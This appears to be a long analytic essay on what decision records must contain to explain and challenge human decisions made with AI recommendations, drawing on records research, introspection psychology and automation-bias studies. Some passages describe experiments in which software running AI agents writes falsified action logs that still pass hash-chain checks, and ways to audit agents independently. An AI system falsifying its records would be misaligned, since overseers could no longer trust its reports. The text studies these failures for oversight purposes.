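Janssen tests a record against a single finding, while Brandes asks what decision records need in general. Brandes calls a record *sufficient* if what it says is true and if someone with nothing else to go on, apart from the material it refers to, can do four things: explain the decision, see the limits of what anyone may rely on it for, re-derive it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes argues that a sufficient record has to answer ten questions.

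| | Question | What a reader needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What did someone claim or ask for, and who was it? | Explaining, re-deriving, challenging |
| 2 | Why was the matter not already settled? | Explaining, bounding |
| 3 | What material did the decision-maker consider? | Explaining, re-deriving, challenging |
| 4 | Who or what decided? | Explaining, challenging |
| 5 | Which rule applied, and how? | Explaining, re-deriving, challenging |
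| 6 | What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four |
| 7 | What does the result not establish? | Bounding |
| 8 | What must stay true for the result to hold? | Bounding, challenging |
| 9 | Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can nobody repeat? | Re-deriving |
| 10 | On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenging |

Brandes justifies each of the ten questions by removing it and checking whether a reader can still do all four things with a record that answers the other nine. If the reader can't, the question belongs on the list.

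Without question 2, a reader of the loan record could not tell whether the officer had anything to decide, so the click at 10:06 would remain ambiguous. An answer such as "two points over the limit, and officers may lend up to 15%" would resolve this. Without question 7, a reader might read too much into the refusal, which does not establish that the man will default or that he could not afford a loan of 8,000 euros. A colleague in the credit card department who saw only the word "refused" might turn him down again because of it.

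Question 9 suits decisions that combine a model with a person. An adequate record need only admit that nobody can repeat the officer's part.

None of the questions is specific to AI. Brandes treats a model's output as part of the material and requires a separate statement of who adopted it and under which rule. In one of Brandes's invented cases, a reviewer departs from a model's suggestion. Three people labelling items for a dataset vote two to one to label an item a medical device, and the model suggests the minority's label. The reviewer applies the labelling policy and accepts the majority's label. The record includes the dissenting vote, the model's suggestion and the part of the policy that decided the matter.

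A bank could record a loan officer's override in the same way. But none of the ten questions covers how much weight the decision-maker gave to the model. An officer could answer them all without making clear whether she would have refused the loan if she hadn't seen the score. This omission matters for AI recommendations, especially if English courts accept Huq's argument that the necessary inquiry depends on the degree of reliance. Brandes does not present the list as the only possible one, and drew it up with an existing format in mind.

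### Four ways for a record to be good

People who call a record "good" may mean any of four things, which Brandes separates:

- *Conformance* is whether the record has the required structure and fields, which software can check.
- *Adequacy* is whether its answers are specific enough for a reader to understand and challenge the decision.
- *Fidelity* is whether what it says about the decision is true.
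- *Merits* are whether the decision itself was right.

If a bank officer refuses an application and types "agree with score" into a compulsory box, the record conforms but is not adequate, because it gives the applicant almost nothing to dispute. "A third of the pay on this payslip is overtime, which he may not keep" is far more useful to him, but it lacks fidelity if she copied the sentence from another file. Even if it is a true account of her thinking, the refusal may be wrong on the merits, perhaps because the man's contract guarantees the overtime. He can then see the mistake from the record and send the bank his contract. Sufficiency in Brandes's sense requires adequacy and fidelity, but it does not require the decision to be right.

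Brandes wrote a format called the *Disposition Record Kernel* (DRK) in June 2026 and later used it to show how little conformance guarantees. A disposition is the status, such as "refused", that someone assigns in response to a claim. DRK is a JSON Schema, a machine-readable description of the structure a file must have. It requires seventeen top-level properties, ten of which hold the answers to the ten questions. Brandes wrote three synthetic records, made 164 copies with one defect each, and checked them all against the schema.

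| Defect | Damaged copies | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| A required property deleted | 51 | 51 |
| A field that answers one of the ten questions emptied | 60 | 0 |
| A field required in that particular domain deleted | 23 | 0 |
| A relation between fields broken, such as a rule that cites unlisted evidence | 30 | 0 |

Basic validation caught every copy with a deleted required property and no others. Three additional checks caught the remaining 113 copies by testing for the fields each domain requires, empty answers and contradictions between fields.

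Brandes rightly calls this an illustration rather than a measurement. The same person designed the schema, the records, the checks and the defects, and built the last three groups of defects so that the schema would accept them. Validation caught 51 of the 164 defects, or 31%, but this is not a general detection rate because it depends on how many copies of each kind of defect Brandes chose to make.

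Two other findings are stronger because a single example is enough to prove each. Brandes reduced a record to the minimum the schema permits, and it was still valid, with no claim, rule, reason or route of challenge. The example records that came with the format passed all four checks, but reading them showed that they were inadequate. They came from a template, so a dispute about a label and a dispute about admitting a piece of software had identical text on how to challenge the result. A bank whose officers pasted one sentence into every file could pass in the same way. Software can flag such repetition, but only by comparing files. Brandes found similarly uninformative text in real statements from online platforms.

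*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measured a related mistake on 64 synthetic cases about AI agents. Treating the presence of a trace or a schema as sufficient evidence led to overclaiming in 75% of cases, and looking for a ledger did so in 50%. Solozobov also wrote both the cases and the correct answers, so these percentages are weak evidence about real systems too.

### True and false records with the same words

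Brandes also wrote a false version of the medical-device record, in which the dissenting vote and the model's dissenting suggestion were changed to agreement and the decision was described as unanimous. This version passed all four checks and read as adequate. By default, one of the checks rejects a record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but the time of creation is itself an entry that someone could falsify. The 24-hour limit is also long for an officer who handles dozens of files.

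A better check of the same kind would not help, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves in a few lines. If two possible histories leave identical records, a rule that reads only those records must return the same verdict for both. When a claim is true in one history and false in the other, either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of them, so a reliable rule has to return "undecidable". The paper is about software agents, but the logic applies equally to loan officers. An officer who worried about the overtime and one who never thought about it can type the same sentence, and a program, an auditor or a judge with only that sentence cannot tell which of them wrote it.

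Evidence from outside the record can settle a question that the record alone cannot. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires a person to give approval through an authorisation server that the agent does not control. For one such email, the agent's chat interface logged a user's confirmation, but the server's log contained no approval. If the server's log is complete, that email alone contradicts the claim. Zhao and colleagues treat another email as undecidable because the firm had lost the server's log for the relevant hour, which may have contained an approval.

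Supporting such a claim requires much more evidence than contradicting it. The firm would need independent records that would have revealed any unapproved email, and would then have to match every email to an approval. Even then, according to Zhao and colleagues, the firm could not establish what the approver understood.

For the loan, the payslip would show whether a third of the pay is overtime. The document server's log would show whether the officer opened the payslip, and the telephone system would show whether she was on a call. If she never opened the payslip and had no other source for the figure, her note cannot be a true account of how she decided. If she did open it, her note is more believable, but she could still have read the payslip and then deferred to the model. These records can therefore disprove a stated reason more easily than they can confirm it, and none of them would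 reveal an honest mistake about her own motives.

Zhao and colleagues advise organisations to state a claim so that records can settle it. It should specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A loan officer considers every application" fails this test. The bank could claim instead that in March, for every refused application between 12% and 15%, an officer with authority to lend opened at least one income document before confirming. The personnel department's list of authorities, the lending system's log and the document server's log could together support or contradict that claim. The applicant would probably like to know more, but the claim, if true, would rule out an officer having confirmed any of these refusals without opening an income document.

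### Sealed records

Suppliers often offer *tamper-evident* logs, which make later changes detectable. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. Altering an old entry breaks the chain, but whoever controls the whole log could rebuild the chain undetected unless an outside party holds a copy of a recent fingerprint.

Some changes of this kind do happen. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. One described colleagues who made mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. In all, 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, which is not the same as falsifying records. A properly sealed log would expose changes like those made before the audit. At the bank,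 it would also stop the complaints department from quietly improving the officer's note nine months later. That matters wherever a court distinguishes original reasons from new ones.

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, propose signed records of what AI agents do. They accept that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is complete or its claims are true.

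Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the difference in *Hearsay*, using software that runs AI agents and records their actions. They made one such program write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The program's own hash chain verified all 28 records.

Human readers also missed most alterations. Dai and colleagues took 115 records, altered a copy of each in one place, and had three people judge every copy. By majority, the readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the unaltered ones. Comparing records with an independent log of the traffic between the program and the model was far more accurate. On a fresh set of runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this check caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

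That success depends on another system being able to copy whatever the program exchanges with the model, which is not possible with a loan officer's thoughts. In an experiment closer to the officer's situation, Dai and colleagues changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so the independent log of messages contained the same false result. Only a separate log of how the test process had ended revealed the change. Similarly, if a colleague wrote down the officer's reasons as she gave them, the note would repeat any false ones. A second record is useful when its writer observed something the officer could not change, such as whether the payslip was open on her screen before 10:06.

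## Whether the reasons people record are the reasons they acted on

Document and telephone logs cannot show that the loan officer is honestly mistaken about her own reasons. Suppose she writes at 10:05 that she is refusing the loan because a third of the pay is overtime, and she believes this, but she would have refused anyone at 14% and would have lent to this man at 9%. Although she wrote the note promptly and in good faith, it lacks fidelity because its account of her decision is untrue. Psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about how often people are wrong about their own reasons.

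### Sincere explanations that were wrong

Serious debate about this question began with Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none of them mentioned its position when an interviewer asked for their reasons. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all denied it.

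In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

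Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons report the causes they judge would plausibly produce such a choice, rather than finding the reasons by introspection. On this account, they will be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A 14% estimate on the loan officer's screen is noticeable and a plausible cause of a refusal, so she may well report its influence correctly. But overtime is plausible too, and she could name it whether or not it affected her decision.

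A study that Nisbett and Wilson briefly describe is closer to the case of an officer using a risk score. Sixty students guessed how people had behaved on average in three experiments, some after learning how one participant had behaved. That information strongly influenced the guesses about some experiments and had no effect on others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. An officer who has to state how much weight she gave a risk score might also answer "some" because it sounds reasonable, but Huq's proposed duty of inquiry depends partly on how much weight she actually gave it.

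Recording reasons promptly would not have helped these people, because the interviewers asked for their reasons within minutes or even seconds. A record made at the time excludes anything the officer might think of in the next nine months, but she can still reconstruct her reasons while typing it.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in the studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who named the Tide box may have been right that it mattered more than the word pair. In the stocking study, we also can't tell which individuals were mistaken, since some would have picked the right-most pair even if position had no effect.

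*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect when an individual gives reasons they did not act on. In the experiment, 120 people looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

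People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13%. Including swaps they reported noticing only afterwards, the figure was at most 26%. For the rest, they explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the swapped face had. Others described the face they had picked, for instance by praising her smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn.

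Raters might have missed subtler signs, so *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) analysed the wording statistically. It compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones, from a second experiment with 80 people, and found very few differences. If that holds for loan files, a bank could not find the mistaken notes by using software to scan for hesitant or vague language.

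Choice blindness, as Johansson and colleagues call the effect, shows that people can sincerely explain a decision they never made. It doesn't show that their explanations of real decisions are false, although the 2005 paper mentions that radical interpretation. Choosing between strangers' faces is also a poor model of lending, where an officer can cite a figure on a payslip. But the bank asks for her reasons nine months later, which is closer to the experiment. If a clerical error had turned an approval into a refusal, she might defend the refusal convincingly.

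### What people can report

Some critics doubt that the classic studies tested self-knowledge properly. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the stocking study fails at least one of their criteria for such a test. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers may have looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen more. In that case, position affected the choice only by setting the order in which shoppers looked at the stockings. A shopper who said the last pair had felt best may have described her thinking correctly.

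*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) generalises this reply. It argues that sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a fair target for introspection. The distinction is sound, but it is of limited help to the loan applicant. He wants to know whether the score settled his case, even if the officer would class it as a cause of her thinking rather than part of it.

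The best recent evidence for introspection comes from choices that resemble lending decisions more closely than choices between faces do. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between two options, such as homes to rent, that differed in nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute, such as size, kitchen quality or nearby traffic. The researchers fitted statistical models to the choices to estimate the weights each person had actually used, and compared these with the reported weights.

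The reasons people gave were a good match for the reasons they acted on. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists and others in the field to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

People might have worked out their weights by watching their own choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. For homes, the reports of the people who had made the choices still explained about twice as much of the variation in the real weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. The people choosing apparently knew something about their decisions that the observers did not learn from seeing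 the choices.

About half of the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. With those participants excluded, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Differences between individuals are a more serious problem for anyone relying on a particular note. Some participants were almost perfectly accurate and others were worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including people's own ratings of their insight, predicted who would be accurate. An officer's confidence in her account of her reasons is therefore weak evidence that the account is accurate.

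The conditions also favoured accuracy. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and asked them about a pattern across 100 choices rather than the reason for one. A busy officer explaining a single refusal has neither advantage.

A bank could still use this method by fitting a model to several hundred of an officer's past decisions, with the AI score as one of the attributes, and comparing the result with what she says about her practice. If she says that the score is one factor among many but it predicts almost all of her decisions, her notes deserve less trust. The score's influence would be hard to isolate, because the score already reflects the debts and missed payments that she would consider herself. The informative cases would be those where the file and the score favor different decisions. Even these would show only how she usually decides,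 which could make it more or less likely that the score settled this application but could not establish it.

### The pull of a wrong answer

None of those participants had a machine recommending a choice. When people do receive such recommendations, automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice although better information is available, as when an officer refuses a sound applicant whom the model wrongly rated as risky. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an officer overlooks a forged payslip in an application with a low risk score.

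In the best-known medical demonstration, an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each image came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion, and the researchers had deliberately made some of these wrong. The most experienced readers chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Soares (2026), writing for the software company Narrativa in *Oversight is only as strong as the evidence behind it*, notes that experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

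Because the errors were planted, the experiment measured how far wrong advice could lead radiologists and not how often a real system would do so. Newer studies find that the difficulty persists with other designs. In the experiment that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports, the AI advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, and most of those overrides were mistakes:

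| Per 100 trials | Followed the advice | Overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (75) | 54.2 | 20.8 |
| Advice wrong (25) | 15.3 | 9.7 |

They therefore followed wrong advice about 61% of the time and rejected right advice about 28% of the time. Richer displays of the advice affected how often people followed it but did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomised experiment with 400 people who solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images. The experimenters tried a permanent warning, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the advice. In some conditions, participants became more confident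 after deciding badly.

Automation bias affects the officer's stated reasons as well as her decision. When she has to enter a reason, she can choose a respectable one from the three factors on her screen. If she writes "high debts and a missed payment," she might have drawn that conclusion from the file or paraphrased the screen. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about how people explain their decisions, she may not know which she did, because the factors would seem to her like plausible causes.

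### A first judgment before the score

A bank could reduce this uncertainty by hiding the 14% until the officer has entered a provisional view and a short reason for it. She can't copy a figure she hasn't seen, and a reader can later compare her first entry with her final decision.

| First entry | Final decision | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, income too thin | Refuse | She reached this result without the score |
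| Lend | Refuse | The score, or something she noticed later, changed her mind |
| Unsure | Refuse | The score probably settled it |
| Lend | Lend | She kept her view despite the recommendation |

Among the four officers imagined earlier, a first judgment would now distinguish the one who worked through the payslip from the one who deferred to the model. The first would enter "refuse", while the second would enter "lend" and then change it. The third, who refused because she feared her manager, would also enter "lend" and then change it, so her record would look like the second officer's. The fourth, who was on the phone, could enter anything. A first judgment shows whether the recommendation changed the result, but finding out why requires a further question and an honest answer.

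There is evidence that this order also improves decisions. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which are features that make people think before they accept advice, such as asking for an initial decision or delaying the AI's answer. These reduced over-reliance compared with adding explanations alone. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, which suggests that loan officers would not welcome such designs either.

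At least one tool already works this way. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025), from Australia's national science agency, describes software that helps people evaluate documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must finish their own evaluations before seeing the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences, and logs any reviewer comments that flag errors in the AI's reasoning. Those logs would be much more useful than a confirmation click. But Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool by simulating the review of one research paper, and did not test whether it changes how reviewers decide.

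Asking staff to record a judgment before they see the model's recommendation has limits even where they accept the practice. An officer who knows she will enter her final decision later may give the first entry little thought. Once she has entered "lend", she may stick to it even when the model correctly recommends against the loan. Some systems also make a blind judgment impossible. When fraud software sends an account to a reviewer, the reviewer already knows that the software found something suspicious.

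### When people must explain themselves

Another approach is to show the recommendation first but require a reason for the decision. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Volunteers who expected to have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. The experiment did not test whether requiring a written reason for each decision has the same effect.

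In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested the effect of requiring people to write a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI suggestion. Students on a data science course wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately flawed: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

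The students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones. Those who only clicked accepted 65% and 81%. The difference for sound suggestions could easily be chance. Having to give reasons therefore made students better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, not just more likely to reject suggestions. The richer displays and warnings in the other experiments had generally not improved this ability.

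Extra clicks did not have this effect. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among those who had to click on each suggestion separately but give no reasons, 31% accepted all eight. Adding an "Are you sure?" button to a bank's refusal screen would probably have little effect.

Tao and colleagues can't say exactly why the requirement worked. Writing takes time, which may have helped, and being asked for reasons may have made people suspect that something was wrong. Half of the suggestions contained a deliberate flaw, far more than a current model would produce in ordinary use, and the exercise did not count towards a grade. The experiment supports the claim that asking for reasons can improve decisions, but the improvement may be much larger or smaller in a bank.

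The reasons were often poor. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often justified it with vague praise, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others appealed to a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always good, without considering whether it suited their proposal. Some repeated the benefits claimed in the model's output. Some students who rejected flawed suggestions wrote "Not really necessary" every time.

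Some students correctly rejected the invented theory but gave a reason that missed the main problem. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned that it was factually wrong, while 18 objected only that it did not fit their argument. Those 18 may have reported their thinking accurately, and if so, their notes show that they had not checked whether the theory existed. A teacher could act on that information, as could a bank if an officer's notes showed that she never checks the data behind a score.

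Requiring a reason can thus improve a decision without producing a reliable account of it. A bank might add a reason box to improve decisions but remain cautious about treating the entries as reliable accounts. Weak notes still have some use when read together. Students who accepted everything typically wrote short, superficial reasons, sometimes repeating one phrase. In the group that had to give reasons, these students spent a median of about two minutes on all eight decisions, compared with five for the others. An auditor who found the same pattern in an officer's files would know to examine them more closely.

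### Stock phrases in hospitals and courts

Hospitals have for decades collected doctors' reasons for overriding software alerts, such as warnings that two prescribed drugs may interact. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle et al., 2007) examined about 292,000 overrides in medical centres for US military veterans. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious alerts, but 53% of the responses to those alerts were "no reason provided". A panel of doctors and pharmacists rated only 20% of the reasons as useful to someone who had to check the prescription.

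This system shows on a large scale that a record can conform to requirements without adequately recording a reason. A program that counted completed fields would have given the system an excellent score, because "no reason provided" counts as a completed field.

Menus of preset reasons save typing and make answers easier to count, but they differ widely between sites. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019), Wright and colleagues compared the menus at ten American sites and found 177 different reasons, with one site offering three and another 100. Three groups of reasons accounted for 78% of overrides: that the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, that the interaction was not clinically significant, and that the benefit outweighed the risk.

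"Will monitor" is partly a promise, so someone can check the patient's file a week later to see whether the doctor ordered the tests. If she did not, the note was at least a poor guide to her intentions. "Benefit outweighs risk" gives a reader almost nothing to check, because it would fit nearly any prescription. A bank designing a menu of reasons for its officers would do better to offer entries someone can check, such as "overtime may stop, payslip page 1".

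These alerts differ from most AI recommendations because they follow fixed rules, and so many are irrelevant that doctors learn to dismiss them quickly. A loan officer who sees a few well-tested scores an hour has less reason to do that. But the data show how busy professionals treat a compulsory field they see too often, and a bank that required a full explanation for every routine file could cause the same fatigue.

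A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants whom a risk tool rated as low or moderate risk, and required judges to give a reason for departing from that default. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges departed from it more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Each stated reason might look acceptable in its own file. Finding the pattern required comparing many decisions, including those where judges followed the tool.

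### Reasons only for disagreement

The hospitals and Kentucky asked for reasons only when a person departed from the system's recommendation, and according to Privacy International, the Home Office's immigration tool does the same. This saves time because overrides are usually less common than acceptances, and an organisation that has tested its system may reasonably fear bad overrides more than bad acceptances. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, about 68% of overrides replaced correct advice with a wrong decision.

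But the rule also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Tao and colleagues make this point about writing tools, where users can accept every suggestion with one click but must evaluate and act on each one to choose among them. An official with a mild doubt and twenty cases left has a reason to ignore the doubt if acting on it means writing a paragraph. This extra work could discourage rejection even though the Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting.

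The asymmetry also leaves gaps where the organisation most needs information. If the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had worked under the Home Office rule, they would have written reasons for 30.5 overrides in every 100 trials, including the 9.7 in which they were right to disagree. They would have written nothing in the 15.3 trials in which they followed wrong advice, so anyone investigating automation bias would have explanations only from the trials in which people overrode the advice.

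Tao and colleagues required students to give reasons for both accepting and rejecting suggestions, so their result does not support a box that appears only when an officer disagrees. If only rejections had needed a reason, which the experiment did not test, the students might well have accepted more flawed suggestions than those who just clicked.

Asking officers for reasons in a random sample of cases, whichever way they decide, would take less work than having them explain every decision. Asking before an officer confirms her decision could improve her thinking in those cases, but would make them unrepresentative of the rest. If she were asked afterwards, the sample would reflect her ordinary decisions, but she would be explaining something she had already done.

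### How staff respond to being recorded

Officers will also adapt to whatever the bank records. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 58 of the 100 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. They mentioned better compliance, efficiency and employee wellbeing. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour, and one described colleagues who became "more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

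The evidence for deliberate distortion is thinner than a summary by Brandes suggests. Chappidi and colleagues list adjusting the timing of records, putting events in favourable categories and falsifying entries as things that people may do, but Brandes says some respondents described colleagues doing them. The respondents reported evasion in more general terms, along with the temporary mass edits before an audit. One respondent attributed some of the evasion to employees who lacked the skills to use the technology.

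The survey is also only indirectly about reasons. The researchers recruited people online who had experience in software development, and most had been in their roles for five years or less. Many of the records participants described were usage logs and performance figures, which software can collect automatically. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish these from records that need human input, such as the reasons behind a user's actions. An officer has far more control over what she writes in a reason box than over the time the server logs for her click.

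How an organisation uses its records may affect what people write in them. In the survey, 74% of respondents said that their organisations kept records to monitor or improve a system's performance, and 51% to verify appropriate use. If the bank used officers' notes in their annual appraisals, a careful officer would write with her manager in mind. She might be unwilling to write "I was unsure and the score decided it", even if it were true.

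### Reasons that the software drafts

A bank could avoid empty boxes by having a language model draft a paragraph about the debts and the missed payment for the officer to approve. The draft would be specific, grammatical and easy to check against the data, so it would pass a test of adequacy more often than the notes busy people write.

The software would have written the paragraph before she reached a view, so it would be very weak evidence of what she thought. The text could become her reasons only if she considered and adopted them. People do adopt reasons that others have drafted, as ministers do when they sign letters from their officials. But a signature under an unedited draft looks the same whether she weighed every sentence or none of them, so even with a persuasive paragraph on file, the bank would have no better evidence of her reasoning than the click at 10:06.

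Doctors who review AI-drafted text do miss errors in it. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, some of which contained planted mistakes. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged. The study tested replies to patients rather than statements of the doctors' reasoning, but a mistake in a reply is presumably easier to notice than a sentence that slightly misdescribes one's own motives.

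A draft may also influence the officer's opinion. Tao and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their expressed views towards the model's, and other work in which writers who accepted substantial AI contributions felt less ownership of the text. If drafts in loan files shift views in the same way, an officer who doubted the refusal might lose her doubts while reading the draft. She would then sign sincerely, but the reasons would have come from the software that recommended the refusal.

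Zhang and colleagues' tool also writes a detailed justification for each criterion, with excerpts from the document and links to the relevant guidelines. Reviewers complete their own evaluations before they see these justifications, so the justifications can't have shaped their first views. Reviewers could still draw on them in their final comments, so a reader would need the earlier version for comparison.

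If a bank uses drafts, it can at least keep the original text, mark it as the software's, and store the officer's edits separately. If an officer deleted the missed payment because the man had shown her that it was the bank's error, and added a line about his overtime, those two edits would be evidence of her own thinking that the draft could not have supplied. An unedited draft would contain only the software's justification for its recommendation.

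## Formats that come closest, and a completed example

A bank that wants to keep its officers' reasons has to decide which fields to store them in. It could borrow from the shared formats that online platforms and hospitals already use to exchange reasons, and from several recent proposals for decisions that involve AI.

### Statements of reasons from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to services that host users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces. When a service removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to send the user a *statement of reasons*. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the law or contract term the service relied on, why the content falls under it, and how the user can seek redress. Online platforms must also submit their statements, without personal data, to the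 European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database.

The database gives hundreds of companies a shared set of fields for one kind of decision, something banks lack for loan refusals. According to Brandes, it listed more than 4.7 billion statements in mid-November 2026. Some of its schema's 35 fields take fixed values or dates, such as the type of restriction and when it ends. Others are free text, where platforms can explain why content is illegal or what facts led to the decision, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

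Brandes compared the schema with the ten questions that a decision record should answer:

- It answers four in full: what material the decision-maker considered, who or what decided, which rule applied and how, and what the result was.
- It answers two in part: what someone claimed or asked for, and what the result does not establish. For the second, a platform can state only that it does not consider the content illegal.
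- It does not answer the other four: why the matter was not already settled, what must stay true for the result to hold, whether anyone can repeat the decision, and how to challenge it.

Brandes did this mapping alone and later raised three of the ten grades, so the exact count is open to argument. The missing route of challenge is clearer, because the public database has no field for it, although the law requires it in the statement the user receives about the same decision. A bank that kept one record for auditors and sent the applicant a shorter one would have to make sure the applicant's copy included the route of challenge.

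A well-designed field can still be filled in poorly. Brandes drew 25 real statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and Twitch, by putting the platforms in random order and usually taking the first statement listed for 2 November 2026. Eighteen of them had no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule, although the schema has a field for it. Of those 18, 15 repeated the rule or category, described the process or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but didn't explain what in the item had broken it.

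A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no second person graded them independently. The result also depends on what counts as a reason. Brandes accepted "Photo Quality Issue" as a reason for rejecting a photograph, but if a reason must state a fact about the item, 24 of the 25 statements gave none. The remaining statement explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it did not use. The sample is tiny and gives a small marketplace the same weight as a large social network, so 18 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole database. It does show that platforms do not reliably give a reason, even with a legal duty and a dedicated field. For example, one platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts.

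Even a well-completed statement would reveal little about how a person treated an AI recommendation. One field records whether software detected the content, and another records whether the decision was automated. If a moderator accepts the software's flag and removes a post, the platform gives its reasons for the removal in the statement but need not record whether she examined the flag. If she rejects the flag, the post stays up and the platform does not have to issue a statement. The Home Office and the hospitals do the opposite, requiring staff to explain only their disagreements with the software.

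The public data can also omit the reasons that platforms give. The European Commission offers daily downloads, which together cover billions of restrictions, in full and light versions. The light version leaves out the long free-text fields, including those for the facts and for why the content broke the rule.

### Feedback on advice to doctors

HL7's *CDS Hooks* is closer to the loan case because it records one person's response to one piece of advice. HL7 sets standards for health software, and CDS stands for clinical decision support. When a doctor orders a drug, for example, her hospital's record system can send details of the patient and the order to an advice service. The service may return a *card* that suggests a lower dose. She can accept the suggestion, dismiss the card or ignore it.

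The record system can then send the service a feedback message with these fields:

- the card's identifier
- the outcome, which is either "accepted" or "overridden"
- the identifiers of any suggestions she accepted
- an optional override reason, which can be a choice from a menu, a comment in her own words, or both
- the time at which she acted

The system sends nothing if the doctor ignores the card, and if she accepts a suggestion, the message has no field for her reason. The message also doesn't identify her, although the earlier request for advice normally does. In this format, the refused loan would be recorded as a card number, the word "accepted", a suggestion number and the time, 10:06, which is roughly what the bank already has.

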